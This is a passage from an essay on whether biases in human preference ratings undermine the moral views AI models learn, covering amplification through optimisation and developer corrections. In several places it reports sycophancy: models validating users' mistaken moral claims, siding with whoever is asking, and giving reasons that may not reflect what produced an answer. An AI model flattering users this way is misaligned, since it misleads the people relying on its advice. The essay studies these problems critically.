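Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss whether the theorem can justify giving the public a say in how AI systems behave. They object that its assumptions are unrealistic, and that anyone using a version with weaker assumptions must show that these hold for AI alignment. The theorem also offers no support where there is no fact for voters to be right about, and someone could use it just as well to justify restricting the vote to experts in ethics. For claims whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's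 attitudes, a large majority is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the raters are independent and competent.

### Does the debunker's dilemma apply to AI models?

The dilemma holds up fairly well against sweeping arguments based on length or raters' backgrounds. But training a model differs from forming a human belief in two ways that weaken the dilemma.

First, optimisation can turn a minor influence on raters into a larger one on a model. Kumar and May could dismiss framing effects partly because most people's judgments don't change much when the wording does. But in the earlier idealised example, a preference for length that shifted votes by 2.5 percentage points shifted a strongly optimised model's advice by 10 points. So an influence too weak to undermine a rater's judgment may still matter in the model.

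Second, at least one influence on models has been both irrelevant and strong. Blank and colleagues changed only which of two models' answers counted as preferred, and this greatly changed how often the trained model gave in to objections. Which model wrote an answer has no bearing on whether a user's objection is correct. This is a clear exception to the dilemma, but it concerns only one behavior on factual questions, and no human raters chose the preferred answers.

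Kumar and May allow for exceptions to the dilemma, since they generalised from a handful of arguments about people. Researchers don't have to rely on that generalisation for AI models, because they can train a model twice with different influences and compare the results, which they can't do when raising a person.

### Can small influences add up, and can developers correct them?

Even if no single feature has much effect, several together might. Suppose each of four irrelevant features multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by 1.2. An answer with one of them would win 54.5% of the time, and an answer with all four would win about 67% of the time. If answers with all four usually took the same moral position, raters would seem to prefer that position quite strongly.

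The philosopher Joshua May replies to a similar worry about human beliefs by arguing that small relevant influences can add up just as small irrelevant ones can. Demaree-Cotton thinks this reply works only if debunkers count just the influences that lead to bad reasoning, since there are countless irrelevant factors of other kinds.

The direction of the influences on raters matters as much as their number. There is no general reason to expect length, headings, firmness and agreement all to favour the same moral position. Some may conflict, as length and agreement seem to in the answers to Reddit posts that Lamparth and colleagues analysed. Small influences might add up, which is a good reason to study features together, but that possibility doesn't yet support a general argument against models' moral views.

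Another reply is that a preference for longer answers may be a preference for more reasons. This makes the vote better evidence only if correct positions are easier to support with good reasons than mistaken ones. That may be true when people with limited time write the answers, because they have less to say for a weak case. It is less likely when a language model writes both answers, since it can argue fluently and at length for either side. Raters would then have to judge the quality of the reasons, because their number would tell them little.

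Developers can also correct for biases they know about. In the example of severe bias above, raters choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Most raters side with the user either way, so the majority vote doesn't show which answer is right. But anyone who knew both percentages could work it out from a large number of votes by checking whether the agreeing answer's share was closer to 75% or 60%.

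Developers could estimate those percentages for factual questions by using ones with known answers. For moral questions, they would have to use cases where the answer seems clear, such as whether a landlord's neglect justifies posting fake reviews, and assume that raters behave similarly in harder cases. They may not, because people probably rely more on irrelevant cues when they are unsure.

Corrections can also go too far. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to reject beliefs that come from human tribalism, and warn that it might also reject justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Training a model to distrust agreement might teach it to criticise users who are right. Because a mistaken change of values in a powerful AI could be disastrous, Dale and Saad think it safer for such systems to revise their values too little than too much, as long as people can still correct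 them. A person deciding whether to trust one piece of advice has less to lose by becoming more doubtful.

### Where the case for debunking is strongest

The case is strongest when a model supports a user who has made a mistaken moral claim. Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured the more validating answer when users made such claims. A user's wish to be told they are right has no bearing on whether they are right. Optimisation could strengthen the preference for validation, and in PRISM-X the models trained on participants' ratings were more sycophantic than the comparison models. But raters in Community Alignment showed no such preference, so how much users should discount a model's support depends partly on which votes it was trained on. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for users to find this out.

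Kumar and May's argument about pairs of judgments also applies to models that side with whoever is asking. In the ELEPHANT study, models often told both parties to a conflict that they were not in the wrong. If the two stories contain the same facts, the only difference is who tells them, and that shouldn't determine who was at fault. At least one of the verdicts is then unjustified, or the model has wrongly treated a shared fault as nobody's. The argument doesn't depend on showing that raters caused the behaviour, because the inconsistency is visible in the answers. Research on raters helps explain the inconsistency and suggests it may be common.

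The inconsistency doesn't show which verdict to reject. Someone who gets two conflicting verdicts about the padded expenses needs independent reasons to choose between them, such as a clear company rule or evidence that other colleagues are being blamed.

Models' willingness to help with harmful requests is another candidate, since Chatbot Arena votes can teach a reward model to prefer unsafe answers. If voters chose those answers because they wanted what they had asked for or disliked preachy refusals, their votes are poor evidence that helping was acceptable.

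Checking a model's stated reasons helps with all of these cases, but it can't show what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem" from earlier research, in which the processes that generate a model's moral statements may not resemble the reasoning those statements appear to express. A model might side with a user because it has learned that users like support, and then offer respectable reasons. Those reasons could still be good, but the user would have to judge them on their merits and could not assume that the model would have reached a different conclusion if they had been bad.

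A user can often test for this. Someone who wants advice about the friend could describe the case without saying which option they prefer, then describe it again as the friend might. If the advice stays the same, the user's preference probably didn't determine it. If the advice changes, the model's support is worth little in this case, whatever the reason for it.
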